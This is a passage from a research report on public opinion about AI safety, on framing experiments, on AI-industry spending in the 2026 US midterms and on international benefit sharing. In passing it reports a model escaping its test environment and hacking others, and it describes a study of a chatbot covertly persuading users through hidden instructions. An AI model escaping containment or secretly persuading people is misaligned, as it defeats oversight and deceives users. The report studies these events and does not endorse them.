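Caution lost only in the oldest poll, where choosing it meant accepting that China might lead. The Fox News question mentioned China as a reason for speed, but voters could choose caution without accepting a Chinese lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) included that risk in its question to 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, and they still preferred safety rules. The results may differ because opinion has changed since 2024, or because people find "rules" more reassuring than "responsible development".

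In the Gallup poll, 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and nearly all respondents wanted rules for AI. A speech about the race with China can therefore appeal to people who also want companies to meet safety standards.

These questions are also a poor measure of how much people would give up for safety. Slower development is not much of a sacrifice for the 64 per cent who already think AI is moving too fast. To learn how much voters value the promised benefits, a pollster would need to name something they want, such as a new cancer drug, and ask whether they would accept getting it two years later for the sake of safety.

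### Preferences in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, which made it harder to agree with everything. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Varying these features experimentally let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

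Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from about 44 to 56 per cent. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People preferred proposals that put safety first, but less strongly than an 80 to 9 majority suggests. Both proposals in every pair involved some regulation, and in some pairs both had the same priority, which pulls the average towards 50 per cent.

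Safety mattered most in Britain, Germany and the United States and less in India. In China the effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may value growth from technology more. Chinese respondents also preferred national to international rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The publics of the two leading AI powers therefore gave the least support to the kind of agreement that could slow both countries. However, the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, and people might answer differently about training more capable models.

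Well-paid, highly educated people in senior jobs cared less about putting safety first than others did. Politicians who hear mostly from such people may underestimate how cautious the public is.

### Why correlation does not show the cause

In several surveys, people's fears about AI correlate with their policy views. Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest preference for safety among those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed AIMS, a 2023 American survey that asked about slowing AI development and banning advanced systems. Support for both was higher among people who saw more risk or trusted the government more. Support for restrictions was lower among people who trusted AI companies or the technology itself.

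None of this shows that raising someone's hopes would weaken their support for oversight, because trust in AI companies could explain both high hopes and low support. Suppose half of a country trusts AI companies, and in that half 80 per cent of people expect great benefits and 40 per cent want more oversight. In the distrustful half, 20 per cent expect great benefits and 80 per cent want more oversight. Even if expecting benefits had no effect on people's views of oversight within either half, a pollster would find that 48 per cent of those who expect great benefits want more oversight, compared with 72 per cent of everyone else.

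The influence could also run the other way. Some of Annenberg's optimists may expect good results because they think the government already regulates AI properly. Elsey and Moss suggest that a question about good and harm may instead capture only a person's general feeling about AI. If so, the answer is a poor measure of belief in any particular benefit.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a June 2023 German government survey of 1,506 people using a Bayesian network, a map of which answers help to predict which others. Support for legal requirements was strongly linked to political alignment and to whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. People who saw AI as a risk also formed their views differently from those who saw it as an opportunity, and ideology mattered more in one group than in the other. But the researchers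 decided in advance that politics could influence beliefs about AI and not the reverse, so the direction of those links is partly their assumption. Randomised tests of messages would better show whether hope changes policy views.

### Why majorities may not decide elections

Voters can want AI regulated without basing their vote on it. In the 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, 70 per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, but 72 per cent said that in daily life they worried about its negative effects only a little or not at all. Concern has grown since then, and AIPI found that 74 per cent of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but those voters may still care more about other issues themselves.

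Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to choose. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas, people answered "about the same" most often for AI regulation. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

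Even a large public majority can have little influence on AI policy. On 29 September, Trump announced that AI companies would police themselves through voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported. The next day, Quinnipiac published a poll that found 86 per cent support for required safety standards. Only 31 per cent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but low approval on an issue does a president little political harm if few of them vote on it.

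Data centres may influence votes more, because voters associate them with higher electricity bills. Opposition to a new one nearby rose from 65 per cent in March to 72 per cent in September, and many candidates from both parties campaigned against AI expansion before the November midterms. If such campaigns succeed, they could slow frontier development by limiting computing power, even if the voters who support them have no opinion about superintelligence. AIPI's results suggest that some of this opposition would weaken if the buildings came with rules and job protections. Campaign spending also affects which of these concerns candidates talk about. Pollsters could find out how much AI matters to voters by asking them to name the issues that decided their vote, without mentioning AI first.

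## What benefit messages do to opinion in experiments

Randomised experiments, unlike polls, can show whether making people more hopeful about AI would change what they want governments to do. In experiments so far, messages about AI's benefits have made people more hopeful without clearly making them less willing to regulate it.

### How to read the effect sizes

Researchers measure a framing effect by comparing the average answers of randomly assigned groups, usually including a control group that gets no message. Suppose people rate their support for AI from 1 to 7, and those who read a hopeful article average 0.24 points more than the control group. This would happen if the article moved about a quarter of its readers up one point and didn't move the rest. Some researchers report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. If the answers follow a bell curve,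 an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 54 per cent of it. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if a message with no effect would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty.

### Hopeful and worrying articles

The most direct comparison of benefit and risk messages comes from an experiment with 3,165 Americans in May 2024, which appeared in the journal *Science Communication* the next year. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a 426-word mock news article about more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition and lessons tailored to each pupil. Another group read an article of similar length on the same topics, with warnings about serious errors, surveillance and students who might never learn to write. The control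 group read nothing further. On scales from 1 to 7, the two articles had these effects compared with the control group:

| Question | Hopeful article | Worrying article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | no significant change | +0.21 |
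| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | no significant change | +0.31 |

The researchers had predicted that the hopeful article would weaken support for federal regulation, but they found no such effect. The last question came closest to asking about speed, and people who had just read about better hospitals and schools wanted about as much caution over new releases as the control group did.

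The hopeful article may still have had a small effect on views of regulation. Judging by the precision of the +0.21 estimate, a drop of up to about 0.15 points would not have been statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that worrying messages change people's expectations more than hopeful ones do, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of message differ in how much they change views on regulation.

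The control group is also a problem. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so its impatient members stayed in. It ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 for the hopeful article and 877 for the worrying one. If impatient people like AI more than others do, keeping them in the control group would make the hopeful article's effect look weaker than it was and the worrying article's effect look stronger. They would have to raise the control group's average by about 0.2 points to explain the whole difference in support for development. Comparing the two articles directly avoids this problem, and their readers ended up 0.91 points apart on that question.

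Shorter messages change opinion much less. An earlier experiment tested single-sentence messages shown alongside pictures. Support for developing AI was 58 per cent among people who saw no message, 59 per cent among those who read that AI could "solve many of the world's problems" and 55 per cent among those who read that it "could spell the end of humanity". Messages this short may not change many minds by themselves.

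### Regulation and subsidies

A promise of benefits can also affect what people want the government to pay for. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this with 2,142 Americans. Some read a short text about AI saving energy in buildings, and others read that AI's electricity use rivals that of whole nations. The researchers attributed each text to a scientist for some readers and to a journalist for others, which made almost no difference. A control group read neither text. People answered on scales from −100 to 100, and the texts changed their average answers as follows:

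| Question | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages, but the 4.2-point drop was not statistically significant. If the message had no effect, a drop at least that large would still occur about 7 per cent of the time. That figure comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test would double it to about 14 per cent, and would also leave the negative message's effect on regulation just short of significance. The two effects are similar in size, so there is little reason to think either kind of message changes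 views on regulation more than the other.

The effect on subsidies was much larger and statistically clear. One likely reason is that the subsidy was for the kind of technology the positive text praised. Someone who learns that AI can cut heating bills can reasonably want help buying it and still want rules for the companies' data centres. Similarly, stories about cures might increase support for public spending on AI in hospitals without weakening support for testing frontier models, though Brodeur and colleagues did not ask about either.

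The negative text also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, while the positive text did not significantly raise them. This may be because the positive text was about buildings and the negative one was about AI in general. The positive text's one wider effect was to make people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription.

A trial by economists at Cornell University may better test promises about pay. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos: on how technology can raise workers' productivity and wages, on how it can replace workers, or on an unrelated economic theory. They would then ask participants about regulating AI, among other things. With about 500 people per video, the trial could still miss a small effect.

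### Why some promises fail to persuade

People may respond weakly to a promise because they already believe it or because it seems too good to be true. Most Americans, for example, already expect AI to help medical research. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals registered their reactions to scripts about AI. Many did not believe a "techno-optimistic" script that promised rapid gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. However, Engagious was looking for messages in favour of safety rules, and an AI company might have written a better script for the other side.

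Many Americans also doubt the promise that everyone will gain from AI. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that in March 2026, 56 per cent of 2,716 Americans distrusted leaders who say that AI will create productivity that "benefits everyone", while 36 per cent trusted them. So people can believe that AI will produce great wealth and still doubt that they will get any of it. If so, a detailed plan for sharing the gains might persuade them better than a forecast of larger gains.

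### Stories of catastrophe

Some critics of risk messages argue that stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group saw five headlines with opening lines about AI causing catastrophe, another saw five about its present harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing the same across groups.

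The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That would support the critics, but the result did not recur in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so a result that appears only once deserves little weight.

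These results concern what individuals worry about. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open whether talk of catastrophe diverts funding, experts or regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policy and invited some to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article reports results only for beliefs about risks and benefits, so it does not show whether any of the headlines changed support for oversight.

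Participants in the third experiment rated benefits and present harms as more likely than catastrophe. In a separate study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked which in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers, some of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI, recommend concentrating on jobs and children.

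The evidence doesn't fully support that advice, because a message people choose as compelling may not change their minds. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did change beliefs about catastrophe, even though people thought catastrophe less likely than other outcomes. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't include a message about AI's benefits, so they can't say whether a promise of cures would have been more compelling than a warning about jobs.

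Hearing about a real incident may make catastrophe easier to believe. In July, Engagious supported its warnings with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August it replaced them with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Participants in August found future dangers much more plausible. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and the groups were small, so the comparison is suggestive at best. In the July groups, people supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that advocates of oversight may not need to convince people of the danger first.

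### Rivalry with China

The best-known experiment on race language is from 2018, well before ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults who all first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three groups then each read a different short news article, while a control group read none. In the first article, a senior security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. In the third, the physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed for AI to be used for the good of all people.

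Zhang and Dafoe asked whether America should invest more in military AI even if that made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. Neither the official's call to stay ahead nor Hawking's appeal changed either answer. The article quoting Musk reduced support for military investment but did not significantly increase support for cooperation. The size of the drop is unclear because Zhang and Dafoe call it slight in the report's summary but put it at 27 per cent in the main text.

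This is weak evidence that race language has no effect, because the control group had also read that a race was under way. The experiment tested whether an official's exhortation had any further effect. Politicians may influence people more by convincing them that there is a race than by telling them to win it. Testing that would require a control group that reads nothing about China. Many people also seemed to find military investment and cooperation compatible, since support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (a correlation of −0.05).

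Later evidence on rivalry messages comes mainly from polls and focus groups. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI can weaken support for restrictions, but found that only a minority wanted rapid development. Some conservative men in Engagious' focus groups feared that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself, and for most of them this became a reason to support a binding international agreement covering both countries.

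### Promising benefits through regulation

A coalition for oversight would probably argue that AI can do great good if governments make companies develop it responsibly. This message matters most for arguments like Amodei's, in which careful development secures AI's benefits. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on wording, tested a similar message. The methods supplement to the institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023.

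In the second experiment, some of the 2,931 participants read about "a better future" in which AI improves life for everyone because companies reveal where their data come from and obey rules against harm. Others read only a criticism of the present, in which companies put profits first and face few rules. Other groups read both. Participants then rated policies such as letting citizens sue AI companies, requiring independent audits of training data and creating a federal commission to regulate AI.

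Comparing the criticism alone with the criticism plus the better future would show what hope adds to a call for oversight. However, the charts in the supplement cover other messages and measure understanding instead of support for policy. For example, a passage comparing AI to an amplifier of society's biases raised agreement that biased AI causes harm to 3.6 per cent above the control group's level. Describing AI as an "echo" of bias raised agreement about the harm from biased generative AI by 1.8 per cent, or by 6.5 per cent when the passage also mentioned powerful people's interests.

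The institute published these charts to support its recommendations on wording, so the hopeful messages may be missing because they did not do especially well. Or the groups may have been too small to tell, with about 225 people in each if the researchers divided them evenly among twelve messages and a control. The messages also concerned bias and corporate power, and a promise to cure cancer safely could work quite differently.

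Researchers could test whether promising cures from AI builds support for oversight by showing one group a message that promises cures, another a call for mandatory testing, and a third the same call with testing presented as the way to get the cures safely. A control group would read nothing. If the third group supported testing more than the second, mentioning cures would have helped the case for oversight. If it supported testing less, perhaps because readers became impatient for the cures, a coalition seeking oversight would do better to leave them out. Researchers would also need to ask about slowing frontier development, since a message might build support for testing while making people less willing to wait.

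### How long the effects last

The published experiments on benefit messages measured opinion soon after people read the messages. The closest evidence on how quickly such effects fade concerns another technology. In a pilot test for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 4,423 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions on what to say when social media came up. It argued to some users that social media benefits mental health and gave the others a balanced account. While the instructions were active, the favourable arguments moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the effect was 0.03 and no longer significant.

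Even strong persuasion mostly fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up with 2,782 people after a median of ten months. Conversations with AI had changed their attitudes on various issues by 12.9 percentage points, but only 1.9 points remained. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. If the hopeful article's effect on support for developing AI shrank by the same proportion as the effect of the AI conversations, it would fall from 0.24 points to less than 0.04.

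Repeating a message does not guarantee a lasting effect. In the main experiment that followed the social media pilot, eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect on political views. Repeated open advertising might work better, or people might learn to ignore it. A brief effect can still matter just before a vote, but it matters much less if legislators spend a year writing a bill.

### From surveys to politics

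Most of these experiments presented only one side of the argument, whereas people in a real campaign would hear both. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard, where people heard a talk on existential risk and a two-sided conversation about it. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Hearing both sides evidently did not cancel the effect, but the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. The survey also did not test any promise of benefits.

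Members of online panels are used to answering questions for rewards, and researchers often make them spend a minimum time on each message or exclude those who don't pay attention. This helps show how a message affects people who read it, but most people would scroll past a 400-word article about AI. The effect on a whole electorate is therefore likely to be smaller, unless friends and news programmes repeat the message.

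People can also say they support regulation without acting on it, and almost none of this research shows whether a message about AI's benefits led anyone to change their vote, give money to a campaign or contact a legislator. Blue Rose Research comes somewhat closer by testing how videos change support for the Democratic Party. Its experiments covered more than 1,000 videos between January 2025 and March 2026, and it reports that populist videos about AI raised that support more than videos on other topics did. Its sample script starts with a forecast that AI will eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years, followed by a promise of guaranteed work, health care and housing paid for by the companies and billionaires who profit.

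ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that the 75 per cent figure has no credible empirical basis. The pro-industry think tank has an interest in discrediting such advertisements, but its objection points to a limit of message testing, which can show that a claim wins support but not that it is true. A campaign that chooses its messages by their test results has little reason to check whether they are true.

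## Benefit messages in American campaigns and lobbying

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the candidate advertisements these groups ran did not mention AI.

### Who pays

Much of the money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. Leading the Future, the biggest network on the industry's side, launched in August 2025. According to federal filings cited in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), it has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Its stated mission includes opposing policies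 that "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world", according to *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (KERA News, 2026). It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. One of its arms, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

Its advertising arm, Build American AI, runs advertisements about laws instead of candidates. It is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) pointed out.

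Public First, the main rival network, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's non-profit, Public First Action, and that Amodei gave $1 million of his own to one of the network's super PACs. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). But Public First Action passed about $24 million to the network's super PACs, and outsiders cannot tell whose money that was. A gift restricted to other work can also free unrestricted gifts for elections.

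Super PACs that favour AI oversight had spent $44.4 million on congressional races by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million on the industry's side, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). Companies also lobby politicians directly. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, KERA News reported. More than $20 million in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, went into state races, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

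### What the advertisements talk about

Leading the Future's donors paid for an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Koltai, who analysed more than 300 online video campaigns, found that Public First's super PACs also praised or criticised Trump to suit the audience.

Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, told NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and that voters worry more about the cost of living and corruption (NBC News Clone, *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*). Leading the Future's spokesman expected more talk later about how AI would improve people's lives. Both networks evidently cared more about electing friendly candidates than about winning an argument over AI.

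The main exception was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. An early advertisement against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Others attacked his former employer's work for the immigration authorities. Wieder's *'I got crushed'* reports that one even appealed to safety, asking whether a candidate with his donors should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". The Anthropic-backed reply was that Bores "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written a law to hold technology companies accountable, with no mention of AI's potential benefits.

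AI's benefits appear more often in advertisements that don't support a candidate. TechNet, an industry association, spent $25 million on a campaign about how AI improves lives, grows the economy and keeps people safe. TechNet's *AI for America is a $25 million initiative* describes the first advertisement, "What If", as showing AI helping to solve major problems while stressing responsible development. This resembles the argument that securing the benefits requires care, but TechNet used it to promote the industry.

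Build American AI combined messages about AI's everyday benefits with warnings about China. WIRED found that a marketing agency working for the group had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video. The article is excerpted in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that opposes the industry. A sample script warned that "China is trying really hard to beat the US in AI" and might take American jobs and children's data. In one paid post, a parenting influencer said that AI helped her stay organised and that it was important to keep building it in America. Her example supports using existing models but does not show why stronger ones should be built sooner.

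Democratic candidates mostly presented AI as a reason for anger. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races with Democratic advertisements about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. The usual themes were living costs and corruption in Washington. The group argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for this message unless their private tests favoured it. That is plausible, though campaigns also copy each other, and the group wanted the message to succeed. None of the advertisements it describes promises voters medical cures or economic growth in return for accepting oversight, although Amodei has made that case in his essays.

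### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use Trump's budget bill to block state regulation of AI for ten years. In a fact sheet, the Senate Commerce Committee promised investment, innovation and jobs, and warned that America could lose its dominance to China. A revised version of the bill added $500 million for AI projects and their infrastructure.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a shorter ban with its sponsor, Ted Cruz, but then turned against it. She said it could let big technology companies continue to exploit children, creators and conservatives. The margin overstates the opposition, because supporters of the ban, including Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clear they had lost.

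Republicans tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, and this time considered using the annual defence bill (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Trump promised that if they succeeded, "nobody will ever be able to compete with America". Build American AI launched a $10 million campaign for a national law (Newsio, *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy*, 2025). Building America's Future, a pro-Trump group that Elon Musk helps to fund, ran a television advertisement calling for a national rulebook that "continues our jobs boom, lowers costs, and leaves China behind" (Daily Caller News Foundation, *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*).

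The advertisement does not show that the boom needed such a law. Investment in AI was already growing quickly while states remained free to regulate it. The group needed examples of state laws that had eliminated jobs or raised prices. Many state laws would also do little to slow frontier development. The RAISE Act, for instance, requires companies to disclose information but does not limit how fast they train models. Overriding it would reduce oversight and might speed development only slightly.

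Republican opponents raised different issues. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called the override "a subsidy to Big Tech". He wanted states to be able to protect children from predatory apps and limit the power and water that data centres use. Nearly three dozen state attorneys general also wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the override. Congress left it out of the defence bill, and in December Trump signed an executive order directing the government to challenge state AI laws in court.

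In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years as part of a wider framework for regulating AI. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The change from a ten-year ban to a three-year one paired with federal rules suggests that promises of jobs and victory over China had not won enough votes by themselves.

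By early December 2026, Congress had not passed an override of state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at one since December 2025. It maintains that neither a president nor an agency can invalidate these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thought the new Congress might agree on a federal standard.

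Politicians who supported the override publicly cited jobs, innovation and China, while those who opposed it cited children, local control and the power of technology companies. These statements show which reasons the politicians thought they could defend, but not whether an advertisement, a donor or a lobbyist changed anyone's mind.

### What data centres promise a town

The benefits and drawbacks of AI are more concrete for people who live near a proposed data centre. On 31 August 2026 Build American AI, which had about $50 million in cash, announced a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It promised that construction "must benefit communities first", according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Supporters hoped voters would accept data centres that paid their own costs, brought in local tax revenue and gave communities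 a choice.

The states the group holds up as models show how hard those promises are to combine. Georgia attracts data centres with tax exemptions, which reduce the revenue the centres bring in. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott required companies to pay for their own infrastructure, which the group praised, but he also paused new grid approvals until an audit was complete. The benefits may also miss people who bear the costs. If a data centre raises electricity prices across a region, neighbouring towns pay more without getting any of its property taxes.

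By Gage's count, voters in November voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Almost 20 of those measures were in Ohio, one of the campaign's three target states, and the industry lost all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

This is strong evidence that the promises failed in those places, but not that 98 per cent of American towns would reject a data centre. Towns that want one have little reason to hold a vote, and the campaign had only about two months to work. Voters may also have doubted the promises but been willing to accept a data centre on some terms, as the AI Policy Institute's June poll suggested.

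Candidates who are hopeful about AI may still want more scrutiny of particular projects. In Utah, both candidates in a Republican primary wanted more openness about a huge data centre near the Great Salt Lake, though one of them, Phil Lyman, told Wieder, "I think the future is bright with AI."

Local rejections would slow frontier development only if companies could not build elsewhere soon enough. A single refusal may only move a project to the next county, but a company that expects to lose almost every vote faces delays wherever it tries to build.

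### The midterm results

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and that anger about data centres helped shape some important races. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the most it spent on any competitive general election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

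It is tempting to conclude that voters rejected the case for faster AI. But the general election results that Gage lists for candidates whom the two main networks supported follow party more closely than AI policy:

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Moskowitz | Lost: Graham, Flint, Buckhout |
| Public First | Won: Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | Won: Ricketts. Lost: De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |

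The results for these 13 candidates matched party more closely than network support. Twelve were Democrats who won or Republicans who lost, while only eight were Public First candidates who won or Leading the Future candidates who lost. In Florida's 25th district the two networks supported opposite sides, and the industry's candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, won.

Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, wanted to make the industry's money a political liability. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost, but both groups listed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so the total is ten people, nine of them Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

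A group's win rate can also look impressive because it picks safe seats. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks were cautious too. According to Sledge, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

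Party affiliation cannot explain the result of the Bores primary, because every candidate was a Democrat. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the same AI law and campaigned on AI safety.

In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #85* that more voters cited issues such as government corruption and the cost of living. Some of the 56 per cent may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than the pace of frontier development.

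The spending may have its greatest effect on politicians it never targets. White told NPR that one of the super PACs' main aims is to send a message to other candidates who are deciding what to say about AI regulation. If so, the super PACs' influence would include deterring politicians from introducing bills, though the losses in November may have weakened the threat. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election and said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort".

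## Offering a share of the benefits in return for oversight

Campaign groups in the midterms promised voters jobs and lower costs, but nobody owed the voters anything if the promises failed. In a benefit-sharing bargain, each side would owe the other something definite, much as in a contract. Most such proposals are for bargains between countries, though AI companies and politicians have begun making related offers to workers and voters at home.

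### How the exchange would work

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three kinds of benefits that a leading AI country could share. The country could provide the means of building AI, such as chips, data and training methods. It could let others use its finished models cheaply, or pass on part of its AI companies' profits. It could also share discoveries made with the models, such as a new drug. In return, the recipient might agree to enforce common safety standards, admit auditors, help stop a third country from getting chips, or give up building frontier models of its own.

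Suppose the United States offers Brazil cheap use of its best models, and Brazil agrees that nobody there will train a model above a certain size without an outside safety test. They would probably start small, with American companies running the models on their own computers and letting Brazilian hospitals and firms connect to them. If Brazilians also rented American computing power, the cloud company could classify the jobs it ran to check that none was training an untested model above the limit. Brazil could easily see whether the models worked and whether American customers were getting better ones, but it would have much more trouble learning whether an American laboratory was keeping a stronger model to itself. If both sides were satisfied after a year, they could exchange more, and if either cheated, the other could withhold its part.

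The exchange can also fail without any cheating, because Brazil has little reason to accept inspections in return for something it can get anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that in early 2025 people in most countries could already use the leading chatbots or download models close to the frontier. Price was still a barrier. They estimated that moderate use of one leading model cost $18 a month, about 9 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. But prices were falling quickly, which makes an offer of cheap access less valuable. About a third of the world's people also lacked reliable internet access, so some governments would gain more from cables and electricity than from a better model.

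### Why the other side has to believe the promise

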